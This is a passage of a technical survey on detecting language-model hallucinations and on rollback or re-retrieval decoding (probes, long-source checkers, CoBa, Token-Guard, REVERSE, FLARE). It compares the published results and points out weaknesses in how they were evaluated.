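At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the step probe caught only about a third of the errors in the first third of the reasoning but more than 80% in the last third, while its precision stayed near 75%. Its AUC was nevertheless higher early on (0.89 against 0.82), so it was better at ranking incorrect sentences above correct ones there. A lower threshold at the start might therefore catch more early errors with an acceptable number of false alarms, though Lu and colleagues did not try this.

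In Lu and colleagues' examples, the prefix score rose quickly after an error and fell only after several correct sentences. A rollback system could delete one sentence when the step score jumps and go further back when the prefix score stays high. The second rule is risky because the prefix score falls slowly, so the system might delete reasoning that the model had already corrected. Lu and colleagues leave all forms of intervention to future work.

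### Whether detectors hold up across tasks

All of these results come from a few kinds of text. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions, with answers from four main models. The AUCs below are for Llama 3.1 8B. Perplexity measures how improbable the model's chosen tokens were, while SAPLMA and ICR Probe read the model's internals.

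| Task | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | SAPLMA | ICR Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Summarization | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Code | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Tool use | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Multilingual questions | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

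The best detectors usually read hidden states, but reading them doesn't guarantee good detection. ICR Probe scored below plain perplexity on every task in the table except code. On the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the three groups of detectors (text only, text plus probabilities, and model internals) each had an average AUC of about 0.66 across all tasks. Summarization, the task closest to long-document work, was hard for every detector. SAPLMA scored 0.67 on it, but 0.57 with the smaller model.

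The benchmark has two important limits for rollback. Li and colleagues labelled whole responses, so the scores did not measure whether a detector found the error early or in the right place. They also trained and tested the learned detectors on different parts of the same dataset, which is an easier test for a probe than a new kind of text would be. The 16 detectors tested did not include the entity probe or Lookback Lens.

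Other studies tested probes on datasets they had not been trained on, with worse results. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes probes that were trained on two sets of questions and did poorly on a third, which differed in answer format and type of error. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained a probe on one mixed set of questions. Its AUC was 0.80 on new examples from that set, 0.60 on TruthfulQA and 0.52 on answers from retrieved documents. The entity probe did much better on unfamiliar medical and mathematical questions. The variety of its training data, about 25,000 answers by five models on many subjects, is a plausible reason, but nobody has isolated its effect.

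### Access to the model's internals

A probe on the writing model requires access to its hidden states. Anyone can read these in an open-weight model, but a closed model's API returns only text and, at most, some probabilities, so only the company that runs the model could install a probe.

An observer model partly solves this problem. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe in one model usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 AUC when it was used on another model's answers. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) applied this approach to real, human-labelled model answers based on retrieved documents. A single probe covered answers from six models, including GPT-4, and reached an AUC of 0.88 to 0.89, depending on the observer. Asking the same observers directly whether an answer contained unsupported content gave an AUC of only 0.42 to 0.73, so their hidden states carried information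 missing from their replies.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu had earlier found that hidden-state probes did no better than chance on the same collection of answers, RAGTruth. But they trained their probes on 400 examples, while Rathmayr and colleagues used 15,090. The later study also found that probes memorize their training data unless something limits their flexibility, so the small training set is a likely reason for the difference in results.

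An observer requires an extra pass through a second model, which took between 60 and 198 milliseconds per answer on an A100 graphics processor. The observer only detects invented claims, so the application still needs a way to make the closed model resume from an earlier point. Rathmayr and colleagues scored finished answers, and their system shortens inputs to 4,096 tokens by removing text from the end, where the answer is. With a long enough source document, the observer would receive none of the answer.

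## Checking the output against a long source document

A detector of contextual hallucination can also work from text alone, by judging whether the source supports the answer. Unlike a probe, it doesn't need access to the writing model's hidden states. However, it has to read the whole source, because the sentence that supports or contradicts a claim could be anywhere in it.

### Why length is a problem

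Most small checkers build on BERT or a related model. BERT is an encoder, a model that turns text into vectors rather than generating text. It accepts at most 512 tokens, shared between the source and the answer. In each layer, every token attends to every other token, so 512 tokens take about 262,000 comparisons and 5,000 tokens take 25 million. BERT also learned a separate vector for each of its 512 positions and has none for later positions.

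A large language model can read far more, but it is slow as a judge. *Token-Level Truth* (December 2025), an article by developers of the serving program vLLM, puts GPT-4's time at 2 to 5 seconds per answer. Large judges also make many mistakes on long sources. *LongNovel* (2026) tested them on summaries of novels, and half of the summaries contained hallucinations. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries flagged and the share of sound ones passed, so guessing would score 0.5.

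| Judge | 16K | 32K | 64K | 100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.588 | 0.598 | 0.547 | 0.517 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.740 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.830 |

DeepSeek-v4-flash's score did not decline at all, so greater length does not make every judge worse. Each of the two longest settings had only 100 summaries, so GPT-5.2's drop at 100K may be due to chance. Llama 3.1 8B scored zero at 64K and 100K because it repeated itself or wrote a new summary when asked for a verdict.

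### Splitting the source and the answer

Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, kept the small encoder and fed it the text in pieces. Their detector, developed at AWS AI Labs and the University of Pennsylvania, works in four steps:

1. It cuts the source into up to 32 chunks and the answer into up to 8, each 256 tokens long.
2. An encoder, RoBERTa-large, reads each chunk separately and produces one vector for it.
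3. An attention layer compares the chunk vectors, with a marker between those of the source and those of the answer. Training teaches this layer which chunks matter.
4. A pooling step condenses the result into one vector, and a classifier turns that into a single verdict on the answer.

This makes room for 8,192 tokens of source and 2,048 of answer. Full attention over that much text would take about 105 million comparisons per layer. Attention within forty separate chunks takes 2.6 million, plus fewer than 2,000 to compare the chunk vectors. More levels of chunking could in theory handle longer documents, but the researchers did not test this.

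The drawback is that words in the answer never attend directly to words in the source. The encoder reduces each chunk to one vector before the answer and source are compared, and that vector may capture the gist of a passage but lose a date or a number.

*LongNovel* also tested a method that checks each short piece of a summary against the matching part of the novel and rejects the summary if any piece fails. At 64K, this lowered DeepSeek-v3's balanced accuracy from 0.68 to 0.51, probably because its mistakes on individual pieces added up. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy rose slightly. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a system that splits the source five times, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks. Small chunks help with a contradiction in a single sentence, and large ones help when the evidence is spread over many sentences.

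### Planted errors in book summaries

Liu, Halder and colleagues built their dataset from BookSum, a collection of book chapters with summaries by human experts. The chapters average 5,101 tokens and the summaries 505. In about half of the summaries, GPT-4o either added a sentence of invented information or rewrote a sentence to contradict the original. The test set has 950 summaries, of which 52% were altered.

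Nobody checked the planted errors by hand. The researchers measured the perplexity of the summaries, which fell slightly after the changes, from 18.52 to 18.26. They took this as a sign of quality, but it could also mean that GPT-4o's sentences are more predictable than the human ones around them. A detector could then learn to recognize the style. Some errors are also visible without the source. One altered summary of Machiavelli calls mercenaries "essential" and then says, as the original did, that they are unreliable. The study did not test a detector given only the summaries, which would have shown how much such clues matter.

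The baselines include two encoders designed for long text (HAT and Longformer) and AlignScore, a consistency checker trained on shorter passages. Another baseline, RefChecker, uses GPT-4o-mini to extract claims and check them one by one. The last baseline prompts GPT-4o-mini directly for a verdict.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy | Summaries per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
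| HAT | 48.4% | 70.6% | – | 41.0 |
| Longformer | 47.9% | 87.5% | – | 18.2 |
| AlignScore | 50.1% | 60.0% | – | 1.4 |
| RefChecker | 52.1% | 51.2% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.1% | 78.7% | 57.4% | 0.79 |
| Chunk-based detector | 54.5% | 73.2% | 67.2% | 18.6 |

A precision of 54.5% is barely useful, since flagging every summary would give 52%. It is also inconsistent with the reported balanced accuracy of 67.2%, given this test set and the detector's recall. If the precision is right, the balanced accuracy should be about 53%, and the detector flagged 66% of the sound summaries. If the balanced accuracy is right, the precision should be about 67%, and the detector flagged 39% of them. The speed comparison is also uneven, because the chunk-based detector ran on eight A100 GPUs and GPT-4o-mini ran through OpenAI's API.

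### What a rollback trigger would need

The chunk-based detector gives one verdict on a finished answer. To trigger a rollback, it would have to locate the error, perhaps by judging each sentence separately, and it would need training on unfinished answers. Making it fast enough may be the easiest part, because the encoder reads source and answer separately. A system could compute the source vectors once, store them, and encode only the newest chunk of the answer at each check. Liu, Halder and colleagues did not try any of these changes.

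False alarms are a harder problem. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured how many tokens pass between the start of a hallucination and the alarm, using 2,700 answers from the human-labelled RAGTruth collection. Each detector was set to average one false alarm per 100 non-hallucinated tokens. The fastest, a recurrent network that keeps a running total of evidence from token to token, caught 24% of the hallucinations, after an average of 11.5 tokens. A version without the explicit running total caught 30%, after an average of 13.4 tokens.

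Hallucinated spans in this collection average about 11 tokens, so the alarm often comes after the false statement is complete. A rollback could still remove the statement if the system knew where it began. But the answers average only about 120 tokens, so this setting would cause roughly one needless rollback per answer without hallucinations.

Most of the improvement over a simple linear detector came from better scores for individual tokens, and accumulating evidence over time contributed less.

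### Scoring every token

Min and colleagues trained TokenHD, a detector that scores every token. It checks solutions to maths and coding problems without consulting a source document, so its results do not show how well it would work on long sources.

The training labels came from four critic models, which read solutions by GPT-4o-mini and quoted the passages they judged wrong. Only 64% of these quotations matched the solution word for word. Then prompting o4-mini to find the exact passages raised the share to 98%. Each token's label is a weighted average of the critics' judgments. The weights, fitted to a small validation set, were about 0.60 for o4-mini, 0.30 for GPT-4.1, 0.09 for QwQ-32B and almost zero for the fourth critic. A token that only o4-mini consistently marks as wrong therefore gets a label of about 0.6.

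For the maths tests, the stronger models GPT-5 and o3 supplied the labels. Precision and recall count tokens here, and F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the labels mark 16 tokens and the detector flags 20, of which 12 are correct. Precision is 12/20 = 0.60, recall is 12/16 = 0.75, and F1 is 0.67.

Min and colleagues calculated F1 only on solutions that contained errors. The 8-billion-parameter version of the detector scored between 0.64 and 0.69 on four sets of maths problems. On one of them, Math-500, it scored 0.65, compared with 0.55 for the much larger QwQ-32B and 0.71 for o4-mini. When Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the solutions, the detector's score on Math-500 fell to 0.41. On code written by GPT-4o-mini, the detector scored 0.41 to 0.49 when trained only on maths, and 0.70 to 0.74 when also trained on code.

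In sound solutions, the 8-billion-parameter detector left 96% to 98% of tokens unflagged on three of the sets and almost 99% on Math-500. Even a false-alarm rate of 1.3% means an average of six or seven flagged tokens in a 500-token solution, and one may be enough to trigger a rollback and retry. The flags may cluster in a few solutions, but the published scores do not show how many sound solutions had no flags.

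The detector is built on Qwen3, which reads from left to right, so it could probably score tokens as they arrive, but Min and colleagues tested it only on finished solutions. They also gave GPT-4o-mini its own wrong answers on Math-500 and up to three chances to correct them. It corrected 16.9% when told only that the answer was wrong, 19.9% with the detector's flags marked in the text, and 20.3% with the reference labels marked. Knowing where the error was helped only a little. A rollback might work differently because it removes the wrong text, which stayed in the prompt in this test.

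### Pointing to the evidence

Knowing which part of the source the model got wrong would also help before a retry. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) proposed a detector that identifies this part. It hides one token of the answer, runs the source and the rest of the answer through an encoder, and compares the encoder's vector for the hidden position with the vector of every source token. If no source token reaches a similarity of 0.68, the detector flags the hidden token. The most similar source token also shows where to find the evidence.

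In one example, the source said a law applied to employers with "four to fifteen" employees, and the answer said "twenty". The detector matched "twenty" to "four" with a similarity of 0.47 and flagged it. In another, an association opposed certain laws, and the summary said it had "urged" them. The detector found the right passage but missed the error because the similarity, 0.79, was too high.

The second result is more typical of contradictions. On RAGTruth, the detector caught 76% to 83% of the text in baseless additions but only 16% to 18% in contradictions. A contradiction usually has a closely related passage in the source, which raises the similarity. The pointers were also less useful for contradictions. In one author's manual check, the top match was useful for 77% of the sound words but only 5 of 41 contradictory ones, so a retry meant to fix a contradiction would often get an unhelpful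 pointer.

LettuceDetect, an older detector that labels all tokens in one pass, had a higher F1 score than Yamada and Arase's method on both question answering (0.64 against 0.55) and summaries (0.45 against 0.40). It also needs much less computation for long answers. Yamada and Arase's method processes the source and answer again for every output token, so a 500-token summary of a 5,000-token document requires 500 passes over about 5,500 tokens each.

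### Speed and errors in a serving system

vLLM's article describes HaluGate, a checker in its routing software that builds on LettuceDetect's approach. One small model first decides whether a question needs fact-checking. If it does, and the writing model has looked something up with a tool, a second model marks unsupported tokens in the answer. A third model then compares each marked span with the tool's results and discards the flag if they support it.

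The whole process adds 76 milliseconds at the median and 162 at the 99th percentile, without a graphics processor. Those figures probably reflect short sources, because the article reports that the token detector alone takes about 125 milliseconds on 4,000 tokens and 365 on 16,000. One check per answer adds little delay, but checking after each of 20 sentences against a 16,000-token source would add about seven seconds.

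The token detector has an F1 of 0.59. It misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of its flags are wrong. vLLM doesn't report error rates after the third model's filtering or from live traffic. HaluGate checks the completed response and can add a warning, block the response or log the problem, but it does not roll back.

Liu, He and colleagues later extended the encoder's window to 32,000 tokens for use in the same software (*Fast and Faithful*, 2026). On sources averaging about 17,500 tokens, their detector had a recall of 0.55, compared with 0.06 for one that cut the source off at 8,000 tokens. Its F1 was 0.50, which means more than half of its flags were wrong. Processing one answer at a time, it took about 17 milliseconds for 8,000 tokens and 67 for 24,000. In a separate test, the extended encoder could reliably use evidence up to about 2,000 tokens away but struggled beyond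 4,000, so a longer window did not guarantee that it used the whole document.

### Labels from other language models

The accuracy figures for long sources depend heavily on language models. GPT-4o planted the errors in the BookSum test, and a language model wrote and altered the answers in Liu, He and colleagues' long-document test. *LongNovel* used several models to plant errors and judge summaries, although people revised the test set. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote some of the errors and was also tested as a judge.

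Human labels are expensive, and annotators often disagree, as Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *FaithLens*. They trained their checker on explanations written by DeepSeek-V3.2 and discarded examples where DeepSeek's verdict differed from the existing label. This removes some mistakes but can leave too many easy cases, so they added a filter for variety. *CORTEX* (2026) identifies RAGTruth as the only public collection of answers based on retrieved documents with human labels detailed enough for token-level tests. The longest document in RAGTruth has only 2,632 tokens. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) relabelled RAGTruth's test answers to reduce errors, and *LEMON* (2026) added answers from three more models, labelled by Qwen2.5-32B.

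As with the entity probe, a wrong label can cause a detector's correct answer to be scored as an error. Planted errors may also differ from those that models make on their own. In *LongNovel*, adding planted errors to the training data raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy at 16K from 0.58 to 0.77, but the test set contained errors planted in the same way, so the improvement might be smaller on natural errors. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) adds that the amount of noise in training labels is often unknown, and that nobody has systematically studied how it affects detectors.

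## Deleting words and trying again: the CoBa summarizer

CoBa (Correction with Backtracking) is a rollback system that works without a trained detector. It uses numbers the summarizing model already has, mainly the probability of each token. When a token's probability is too low, CoBa deletes words and looks for another way to continue. Researchers at Cornell University and Google DeepMind introduced it in October 2023 in *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization*.

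### An error that begins one word early

In CoBa's main example, the source is a short text by someone who lives with a dog. It mentions no city or country, but a model using greedy decoding summarizes it as "I live in New York." After "I live", the model gives "in" a higher probability than "with". The word "in" is not wrong in itself, but it commits the model to naming a place. Since the source names none, the model spreads its probability over many places, and none reaches 0.2. CoBa therefore deletes "in", tries "with", and gets "I live with my dog."

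Deleting only "New York" would not have helped, because any other city would be just as baseless.

King, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Say What You Don't Know*, suggest why summarizers run into such dead ends. News datasets often pair an article with a summary that contains facts missing from the article. In a sample of 43 summaries about football signings, 88% gave the player's position, so a model learns that such a summary should include one. When an article about a striker didn't give the player's position, the model BART wrote "midfielder", which is common in the training data.

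### Two warning signs

CoBa's first test flags a token if its probability is below a threshold δ:

p(sₜ | C, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) < δ

Here C is the source and sₜ is the next token of the summary. The researchers set δ to 0.2 for Flan-T5 XL, an older Google model, and to 0.3 for LLaMA.

An optional second test looks for words that have no close match in the source. It uses embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside a model. Related words tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The test flags a proposed token v if even the nearest source token c is too far away:

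min over c in C of [1 − cos(e(v), e(c))] > φ

The distance is zero for two vectors that point the same way. The threshold φ was 0.5 for Flan-T5 and 0.9 for LLaMA.

To check both ideas, the researchers ran Flan-T5 XL on summaries in which people had marked the hallucinated spans. The first token of a hallucination had an average probability of about 0.2, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for non-hallucinated tokens. It was also the furthest from the source on average. This agrees with Snel and Oh's finding that the first token is the easiest to detect.

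However, the probabilities varied widely around these averages, and other models had written the summaries. Under greedy decoding, a model always picks its own most probable token, so its own hallucinations probably have higher probabilities than these.

The probability test misses errors to which the model assigns high probability, and the distance test misses errors made from the source's own words. For example, if an article names two players and the summary credits the wrong one with a goal, the distance is zero.

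The distance test can also remove something true. One article called a football club "Scunthorpe", and the greedy summary used its full name, Scunthorpe United. CoBa removed "United", which was a contextual hallucination even though the full name was correct.

### Searching for another wording

CoBa uses depth-first search, which follows one path until it gets stuck and then returns to the most recent point with an untried option:

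1. The model proposes a token, and CoBa tests it.
2. If the token passes, CoBa adds it to the summary and moves on.
3. If it fails, CoBa records it as rejected after this exact prefix and looks for another token that passes.
4. If no token passes, CoBa deletes the last accepted token, records it as rejected after the shorter prefix, and searches again from there.

Rejecting "in" after "I live" doesn't prevent the model from using "in" elsewhere. If the search goes back to the start of the summary, CoBa continues even if no token passes.

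Because probabilities add up to one, at most five tokens can reach the 0.2 threshold at any position, so CoBa has few options to search. With greedy decoding and the probability test alone, if the most probable token fails, so do all the others, and CoBa has to go back. The second choice at the earlier position must have a probability of at least 0.2, which is impossible if the first choice had more than 0.8. If "in" had a probability of 0.85, "with" could have at most 0.15, and CoBa would delete "live" as well. The method therefore works best when the model had already given substantial probability to two wordings.

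This search can take very long, so CoBa limits the total number of forward and backward steps to ten times the maximum summary length. The experiments set that maximum at 200 tokens, which allows 2,000 steps. If CoBa reaches the limit, it turns backtracking off and writes the summary with greedy decoding. This happened in fewer than 3% of cases at moderate thresholds. Those summaries get no protection against hallucinations, although they may need it most.

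### An earlier system that could refuse

CoBa's developers acknowledge that an earlier system, King and colleagues' PINOCCHIO, is very similar, and write that they learned of it only after finishing their own work. PINOCCHIO uses beam search, which extends several candidate summaries at once, and keeps a record of rejected paths. When it rejects all the leading continuations, it deletes the last token of every candidate.

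The main difference is that PINOCCHIO can produce no summary when its search fails, whereas CoBa always produces one. Human raters judged 42% of PINOCCHIO's news summaries fully consistent with the source, compared with 29% of BART's. For descriptions of scientific concepts, the figures were 40% and 21%.

PINOCCHIO skipped about a quarter of the cases, which raises these percentages. But the number of fully consistent summaries also rose, from about 81 to 89 for news and from 56 to 82 for science, so skipping hard cases explains only part of the improvement. Fluency fell slightly, from 4.79 to 4.65 out of 5 for news. King and colleagues also found in early tests that settings chosen for BART did not carry over directly to another summarizer, PEGASUS.

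### Better scores on short news articles

CoBa's developers tested it on three collections of news articles. For one of them, Newsroom, they used a random sample of 5,000 articles. The scores below are AlignScores for Flan-T5. A separate model scores how well the source supports each summary, and higher is better.

| Method | Newsroom | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.765 | 0.723 | 0.840 |
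| Lookahead at every token | 0.816 | 0.767 | 0.874 |
| CoBa, probability test only | 0.821 | 0.752 | 0.869 |
| CoBa with distance test | 0.865 | 0.791 | 0.884 |

The distance test pushes the model towards words from the source, and an automatic judge may give copied wording higher scores, so CoBa's advantage may be smaller than it looks. The evaluation did not use human raters.

CoBa helped more when the model sampled at random. On Newsroom, sampling alone scored 0.636, and adding the probability test raised this to 0.800. CoBa did not combine well with context-aware decoding, which adjusts the model's probabilities to favor the source over its prior knowledge. The combination scored lower than CoBa alone on all three collections, with 0.773 on Newsroom.

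Lookahead, the slowest method in the table, comes from Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*. Before choosing a token, the model writes out a complete summary for each leading candidate. It then picks the token with the highest combined score:

log P(summary so far | source) + w · (faithfulness of the completed summary)

The weight w determines how much faithfulness counts. Wan and colleagues' method completes the summary for each candidate because existing measures of faithfulness work poorly on fragments. With five candidates per step, a 50-token summary requires about 6,000 extra tokens. The 5,000 Newsroom summaries took 108 hours, or about 78 seconds each.

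CoBa does extra work only after a flag, and its reported speedup is more than tenfold. If that speedup is relative to lookahead at every token, CoBa would take less than 8 seconds per summary.

The CoBa experiments did not include ordinary beam search, a standard method that might achieve some of the same improvement. Wan and colleagues found that beam search with ten candidates raised one automatic faithfulness score on CNN/Daily Mail from 69.6 to 84.2, though it didn't help on XSum by the same measure.

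### Newer models and longer sources

CoBa helped LLaMA much less. On Newsroom, LLaMA's AlignScore rose from 0.701 to 0.715 with the probability test and to 0.729 with both tests. On the other two collections, the score rose by less than 0.01 even with both tests.

CoBa's developers attribute LLaMA's smaller gains to its summaries being more faithful to begin with. By AlignScore, this is true only on XSum. On Newsroom and CNN/Daily Mail, LLaMA started well below Flan-T5 and still gained less. The thresholds may have suited LLaMA less well, or it may have been more confident in its errors, but the experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

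CoBa does not seem to have made the summaries less useful. Flan-T5's Newsroom summaries had similar lengths with and without it. Their word overlap with human-written summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.312 without CoBa, 0.313 with the probability test, and 0.306 with both tests. Word overlap is a weak check, since the human summaries often had a different style.

The articles were also short by current standards. *Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018) reports an average of 659 words per article and 27 per summary. The shortest biography in Zhou and colleagues' tests was roughly 200 times as long as the average *Newsroom* article.

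CoBa's distance test probably becomes less useful as the source grows. It measures the distance to the nearest source token, which added text can reduce but never increase. A very long document contains most common words and many names, so an invented detail is more likely to match something in it. A longer summary also gives the probability test more chances to raise a false alarm.

### Token-Guard: repairing a few words at a time

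Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, also check tokens during decoding, but their system can repair a short stretch without deleting everything after it. Each candidate token gets a score:

score = 0.6 · cos(h, h̄) + 0.4 · p

Here h is the token's hidden state, h̄ is the average hidden state of the tokens accepted so far, and p is the token's probability. A token passes if its score is at least 0.4. A token with a probability near 1 therefore passes almost regardless of its hidden state, so the test lets confident errors through. A very improbable token also passes if its similarity is above about 0.67. After the first token, the test compares each token with the answer so far, not with the source, so a wrong name on the right topic may score well.

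Token-Guard then groups the accepted tokens into segments and scores each one, partly by its similarity to the input. It accepts segments that score at least 0.75 and discards those below 0.55. For scores in between, the model rewrites the weakest token and its two neighbors, up to three times. It leaves later segments unchanged, which saves work but may preserve text that builds on the error. Finally, Token-Guard assembles and scores whole answers. If none is good enough after repeated attempts, it replies that it cannot answer.

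Token-Guard raised the average F1 of Llama 3.1 8B from 28.3 to 51.0 across seven sets of questions. F1 measures word overlap with a reference answer, so it measures hallucination only indirectly. Self-RAG, a system that retrieves documents and critiques its own output, scored slightly higher at 51.8.

Some of Token-Guard's improvement comes from its prompts, which instruct the model to rely on the input and specify the answer format. On two of the question sets, removing these prompts lowered the average F1 from 56.2 to 43.9. Removing the token scores lowered it further, to 37.3.

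Token-Guard uses far more computation than asking the model to reason step by step. On four of the sets, it averaged 12,113 tokens and 113 seconds per question, compared with 777 tokens and just under 10 seconds. But extra computation alone doesn't explain the better answers. Guided decoding, another search method, used 15,295 tokens per question on the same four sets, and its average F1 across all seven was only 34.7.

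With a 3-billion-parameter model, Token-Guard scored only 15.7 on RAGTruth, compared with 32.7 for step-by-step reasoning. Zhu and colleagues blame the long context, but RAGTruth's documents are fairly short.

Token-Guard can also choose the wrong detail from the source. When asked for the least common religion in Greater Manchester, it answered "Buddhist", although the passage listed Buddhists at 0.2% and Sikhs at 0.1%. Both words appear in the source and fit the topic, so neither probability nor similarity is likely to reveal the mistake.

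### Banning the rejected word

After a rollback, CoBa bans the exact token it deleted. Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Generate, but Verify*, decided against such bans in REVERSE, their image-description system. They found that bans often blocked harmless words such as "a" or "the", which made the text less fluent.

REVERSE uses a model trained to mark doubtful phrases. When the probability of such a mark crosses a threshold, the system returns to the end of the last confident phrase and samples again at a higher temperature. It also adds a hint to the prompt that lists the suspect phrases. After ten failed attempts, it goes back to the last sentence boundary. After 50, it keeps the text and warns the user. (SHARS, a text system, works with whole sentences from the start.)

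Yang and colleagues' verifier-guided decoding, from July 2026, avoids the problem with "a" and "the" by banning only the flagged object's name and synonyms.

The AMBER benchmark lists the objects in each image, so it can measure both the hallucinated objects these systems remove and the real objects they leave out. In the results below for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the error score reflects how many of the mentioned objects are absent from the image. Coverage is the share of real objects that the descriptions mention.

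| System and setting | Error score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No rollback | 7.8 | 51.0% |
| REVERSE, normal | 6.0 | 52.2% |
| REVERSE, strict | 4.0 | 26.9% |
| Verifier-guided, normal | 4.4 | 50.8% |
| Verifier-guided, strict | 2.8 | 38.2% |

At its normal setting, verifier-guided decoding removed many errors and lost almost no real objects. At the strict settings, both systems made fewer errors but left out much more of the image. Verifier-guided decoding did better overall, but this doesn't prove that bans work better than resampling, because the two systems also use different detectors.

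In a separate test, Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues measured what each part of REVERSE contributed. Training alone lowered the error score from 7.8 to 7.2, and resampling lowered it to 6.0. The hint did not reduce errors further, but it raised coverage from 51.0% to 52.2%.

How well rollback works depends heavily on the detector. When Yang and colleagues kept the same rollback procedure but triggered it using only the model's confidence, the error score rose to 8.5, worse than with no rollback. CoBa's probability test uses the same kind of signal and helped with news summaries, but this result shows that deleting uncertain words can also do harm.

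When Yang and colleagues ran verifier-guided decoding on 4,500 images from another collection, NoCaps, 85% of the captions needed no rollback, and only 13 captions reached the limit of 40 retries. The improvement was smaller on this collection, with the share of captions that mentioned an object known to be absent falling from 8.9% to 7.9%. The strict setting lowered it to 5.0%, but the captions then matched human descriptions noticeably less well.

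The tradeoff also depends on the model. With Qwen2-VL, the normal setting cut the error score on AMBER from 7.4 to 1.9, but coverage fell from 68.4% to 55.6%. Yang and colleagues had chosen the threshold for this setting to keep 90% of correctly mentioned objects in separate calibration images, so a threshold can remove more correct detail than calibration suggests.

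## Fetching new documents when confidence drops: FLARE and its successors

CoBa and similar systems choose among wordings to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability. That doesn't help when the model lacks the relevant fact, because a second attempt at a date, for example, draws on the same information as the first. FLARE (Forward-Looking Active Retrieval) adds new information to the prompt before the retry, a step known as re-retrieval. When a drafted sentence looks doubtful, FLARE discards it, searches a collection of documents, and has the model write the sentence again using the results. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, and later systems often use it as a baseline.

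### Draft, search, rewrite

At each step the model drafts one sentence, and FLARE checks the probability of every token in it:

yₜ = ŝₜ, if p(w) ≥ θ for every token w in ŝₜ
yₜ = LM(D, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), otherwise

Here ŝₜ is the draft, x is the user's request, y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the sentences accepted so far, and D is the set of documents the search returned. LM(…) is a new sentence that the model writes given the inputs in parentheses. FLARE never searches when the threshold θ is 0 and searches at every sentence when θ is 1.

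Suppose θ is 0.5 and the model drafts "Harwick Bridge opened in 1874", with these invented probabilities:

| Harwick | Bridge | opened | in | 1874 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.31 |

The year's probability is below 0.5, so FLARE discards the sentence and searches. If it finds an article that dates the opening to 1881, the model will probably write "Harwick Bridge opened in 1881". FLARE accepts the rewritten sentence without a second check, so errors from a bad search result can end up in the answer.

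If the model had given "1874" a probability of 0.80, FLARE would have kept the draft, including the error. Uncertainty about wording alone can also trigger a search, since one low-probability token is enough. If each harmless token has a 1 in 20 chance of falling below the threshold, independently of the others, a correct 25-token sentence has a 72% chance of triggering a needless search.

### Searching with a draft that may be wrong

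FLARE builds its search query from the draft, which may contain the error the search is meant to fix. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware. Searching for that sentence may return pages about the wrong university.

FLARE has two remedies. The first masks every token whose probability is below a second threshold, β, so the query in the bridge example becomes "Harwick Bridge opened in". The second has another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, write a question that the doubtful phrase would answer, such as "In what year did Harwick Bridge open?" On questions that combine facts from two Wikipedia articles, masking with β = 0.4 raised the share of exactly correct answers from 48.8% to 51.0%. Generated questions worked about as well as masking on two other tests.

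Both remedies depend on the false word having a low probability. If the draft also named the wrong architect with high confidence, masking would remove the year but leave the architect's name in the query, and the search might favor pages about that person's other bridges.

### FLARE's results in 2023

Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE with text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, on up to 500 examples per task. The first three columns below show the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answers, and the last shows an automatic score for factual consistency.

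| Method | Two-article questions | Yes-or-no commonsense questions | Ambiguous questions | Topic summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 28.2 | 72.9 | 33.8 | 47.1 |
| One search before writing | 39.4 | 68.6 | 40.0 | 52.4 |
| Search every 16 tokens | 43.2 | 71.2 | 39.9 | 51.8 |
| Search at every sentence, using the previous one | 39.0 | 71.0 | 39.9 | 52.6 |
| FLARE | 51.0 | 77.3 | 41.3 | 53.4 |

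The advantage was large on the two-article questions but small on the last two tasks, where a difference of about one point could be due to chance. FLARE brought no significant gain on two other datasets, one of short dialogue replies and one of long answers to open-ended questions.

Most of FLARE's improvement on the two-article questions came from using the upcoming sentence as the search query instead of the previous one. When the system searched at every sentence, this change raised accuracy from 39.0% to 48.8%. The confidence threshold mainly reduced the number of searches, since accuracy stopped rising once the system searched at about 60% of sentences. On the yes-or-no questions, the threshold also protected accuracy, which fell when the system searched at more than half of the sentences.

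*Self-Augmenting Retrieval for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same look-ahead idea to diffusion text models. It queries with words that the model has proposed but not yet fixed.

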